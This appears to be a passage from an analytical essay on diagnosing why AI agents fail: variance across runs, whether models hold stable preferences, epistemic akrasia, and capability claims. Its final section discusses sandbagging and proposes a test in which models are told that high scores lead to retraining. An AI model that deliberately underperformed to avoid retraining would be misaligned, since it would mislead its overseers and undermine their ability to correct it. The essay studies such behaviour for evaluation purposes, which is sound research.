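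*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes intervention tests to find the causes of the varying errors. An experimenter would repeat the important information just before the agent's decision, to see whether the agent had lost track of it. In other runs, the agent would get a tool or a prompt for requesting information, to see whether it had failed to look. The post attributes any failures that survive both changes to the model's values, and predicts that lost context explains most of the incoherence, but it reports no results. The tests would need unchanged reruns for comparison, since at an incoherence of 0.4 on pass-or-fail scoring, two in five failures would disappear without any intervention. The remaining failures wouldn't all come from the model's values, since failures caused by limited reasoning could also survive both changes.

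### Why one run can't identify the cause

Suppose an agent fails at the same task in 60 of 100 runs. In 30 of those it skips a file, in 20 it copies a figure wrongly, and in 10 it makes up a supplier's name. An investigator who reads one failed run has an even chance of seeing a skipped file and blaming a lack of effort. That may be right for that run, but it would not accurately explain why the agent fails at the task. An accurate explanation has to describe the mix of failures, which takes many runs to find. The problem is likely to be worst on long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variation and where a single run takes the longest to repeat.

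Variation alone doesn't identify the cause either. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, its answers varied but its score didn't, so whether the failure counts as bias or variance depends on whether the experimenter compares answers or scores. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash often gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Both models lacked or couldn't produce the necessary information, but their errors varied by different amounts.

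Occasional success is more informative than varied failure. If a model gets a hard-to-guess answer right in 40 of 100 runs under the same conditions, the information must have been available, and the model must sometimes have been able to do the reasoning. Missing information is a poor explanation for the other 60 runs, unless the model had to search for the information and sometimes failed to find it.

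### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model had lasting preferences, its effort could serve them or fall short of them, as a person's can. The evidence that models have such preferences is mixed. The models that rated their motivation did so consistently, and they usually chose the task they had rated higher in a separate session. Their answers were more consistent than random answers would be.

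Hägele and colleagues found that answers to questions about risky attitudes also became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. The researchers also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the spread of those numbers, which also grew with reasoning length. The larger spread is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because the measure also registers a difference when two replies take the same position but give different reasons or examples.

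Consistent ratings are also limited evidence that a preference belongs to the model and not to a character it is playing. The model may have learned how a helpful assistant talks about tasks and be giving that character's answers. Its ratings would then be stable as long as it kept to that character, but might change if a prompt assigned it another one. To show that the preference is the model's own, an experimenter would need to vary both the character and the format of the question and find the same choices each time.

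Hägele and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that stable goals are unlikely to appear by themselves. They describe language models as systems that move step by step through a huge space of possible states, and point out that almost none of the possible systems of this sort pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies, with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, and training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says his point was that developers have to work for every such property. The theoretical argument therefore can't show how much stability training has already produced.

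Diagnosis may not require very stable goals. People are inconsistent too. A reader of RobertM's post describes someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, although their record shows that they won't follow through. Most of us would still say that this person knows better. For a model, the request can supply the goal. If a user asks for the total of all the invoices, it makes sense to ask whether a run did what that goal required, even if the same model would pursue a different one under another prompt.

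### Whether a model can know better

The claim that a model "knew better" raises a further problem, because different processes in the model may have different information. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can have information. A model contains information if someone could recover it from the model's internal states. It uses the information if this affects which conclusions it reaches or keeps. The information is available to its self-assessment if it affects the model's judgments about whether those conclusions are justified.

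Experiments suggest that what a model contains, what it uses and what it reports can differ. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model itself. That result shows only what the model contained. Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues for evidence of use. They found that Gemma's confidence in an answer predicted whether it would keep the answer when challenged. "It knew" could mean that the model contained the information, used it or could report it, and each meaning would call for a different fix. If a classifier finds a right answer that the model never produces, the model contains the information, but there is no sign that it could have used it.

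Philosophers call it "epistemic akrasia" when someone believes something while also believing that the belief isn't justified. In one of Agolli's examples, an agent correctly concludes from a software library's code that one of its functions has a security flaw. A usually reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one tend to be defective, though this time the warning is mistaken. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion.

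In another example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly judges that the conclusion is unjustified, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The security agent has the same conflict, but it should keep its conclusion and needs a better-informed self-assessment, while the auditing agent should drop its conclusion. A developer who knows only that a conclusion and a self-assessment disagree can't tell which one to fix.

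A good self-assessment doesn't solve this problem, as Agolli shows with invented numbers. An evaluator has warned about 1,000 conclusions, of which only 100 rest on sound reasoning. The agent has an internal signal that tracks soundness fairly well, and it keeps 140 of the conclusions, including 95 of the sound ones. Its self-assessment can't use that signal but relies on another clue, and it judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly. Yet it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound. A rule that withdrew everything the self-assessment rejected would therefore remove 57 good conclusions and only 44 bad ones, even though the self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall.

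Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could make things worse, because the agent might learn to approve everything. Agolli recommends checking a conclusion when the self-assessment conflicts with it. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for reporting a sound conclusion, loses 1 for reporting an unsound one, and loses 0.2 for each check that reveals which it is. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points.

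These numbers show that a system could work this way, but Agolli acknowledges that they don't establish that any current system does. The existing experiments measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. The same caution applies when a reasoning trace contains a doubt that the final answer leaves out, since the doubt may be a false alarm that the model was right to ignore.

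The two conflicting states also may not belong to one agent. A model that states a conclusion in reply to one prompt and criticises it in reply to another may just be responding to different prompts. Agolli suggests testing this by changing the internal signal while keeping the evaluator's warning the same, then changing the evaluator's record while keeping the signal the same. If the signal affects only whether the agent keeps its conclusion, and the record affects only the self-assessment, that is good evidence that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds. Choosing a repair is equally difficult whether the conflict is between two beliefs or two processes.

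### Describing a failure without describing an agent

One can argue that the four causes don't require an agent, because each can describe how a model performs under stated conditions. Harding and Sharadin treat today's models as non-agents for the purposes of their account, and they note that people ascribe abilities to things that plainly have no goals, as when they say that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture. This argument is good, but it is stronger for some of the causes than for others.

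A diagnosis of missing information works best when the information is missing from the context. Suppose a model never gets the total right without invoice 1044 but gets it right in 95 of 100 runs with it. That result is about a file and a success rate, so it would mean the same thing whether the runs came from one agent, many agents or none. Claims about stored knowledge need more care, because the model may contain a fact that it can't use. These claims also make sense without an agent, as long as the investigator says which test the model passed.

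The diagnosis of limited reasoning applies nearly as well to a system without stable goals. The claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't reliably write out the moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, with given prompts and a given token limit, doesn't assume that the model has lasting goals. The experimenter does need a way to tell what counts as an attempt, so that refusals and lists that break off early aren't counted as failed reasoning. The test for trying can provide one if the experimenter allows for random variation.

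Calibration is a statistic over many answers. A model is calibrated at 80% confidence if 80% of the answers it gives at that confidence are right, whether or not it holds beliefs. Explaining a single error by saying that the model "was sure" is more problematic, because that can be true on one measure of confidence and false on another. Claims about how the model weighed its evidence have the same weakness.

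Of the four causes, lack of effort loses the most meaning when applied to a system without stable goals. Disengagement can still be defined as a model doing worse in one condition than in another, which doesn't require the model to be an agent. But "lack of effort" also implies that the model fell short of its normal level, and the comparison doesn't establish that the better performance is the normal one. A model at a low effort setting does less than it would at the maximum, but it may be working exactly as intended. Whether a skipped file is a fault depends on what the user asked for and could reasonably expect.

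Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is the only kind of low effort that requires an aim. The aim doesn't have to last beyond the run, but diagnosing sandbagging requires evidence of it, and a count of skipped files isn't enough. An experimenter could vary what the model would gain by failing, for instance by telling it in some runs that a high score will lead to retraining. If the model fails more often in those runs, on tasks it otherwise does reliably, an aim becomes a plausible explanation. This test works only if the prompt doesn't hint that the model should fail, because otherwise the model may just be following instructions.
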